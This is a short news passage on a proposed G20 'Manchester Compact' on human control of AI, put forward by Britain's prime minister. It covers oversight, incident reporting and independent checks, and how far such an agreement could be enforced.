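On the day Amodei published his plan, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

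The compact has no agreed text yet, so nobody can say who would report, how often or to whom. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which matters because developers can't use foreign rivals as a reason to avoid a rule that those rivals must also follow. But the G20 can't fine anyone, and it works by consensus, so wording that both countries accept may be vague.

A vague agreement could still lead to national reporting requirements, as voluntary climate reporting did after the G20's Financial Stability Board took it up. If the compact produced a common form for reporting incidents and missed safety goals, national governments could adopt it later with far less argument about what companies should report.

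Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. In the meantime, Britain's AI Security Institute will have to keep asking developers for access.
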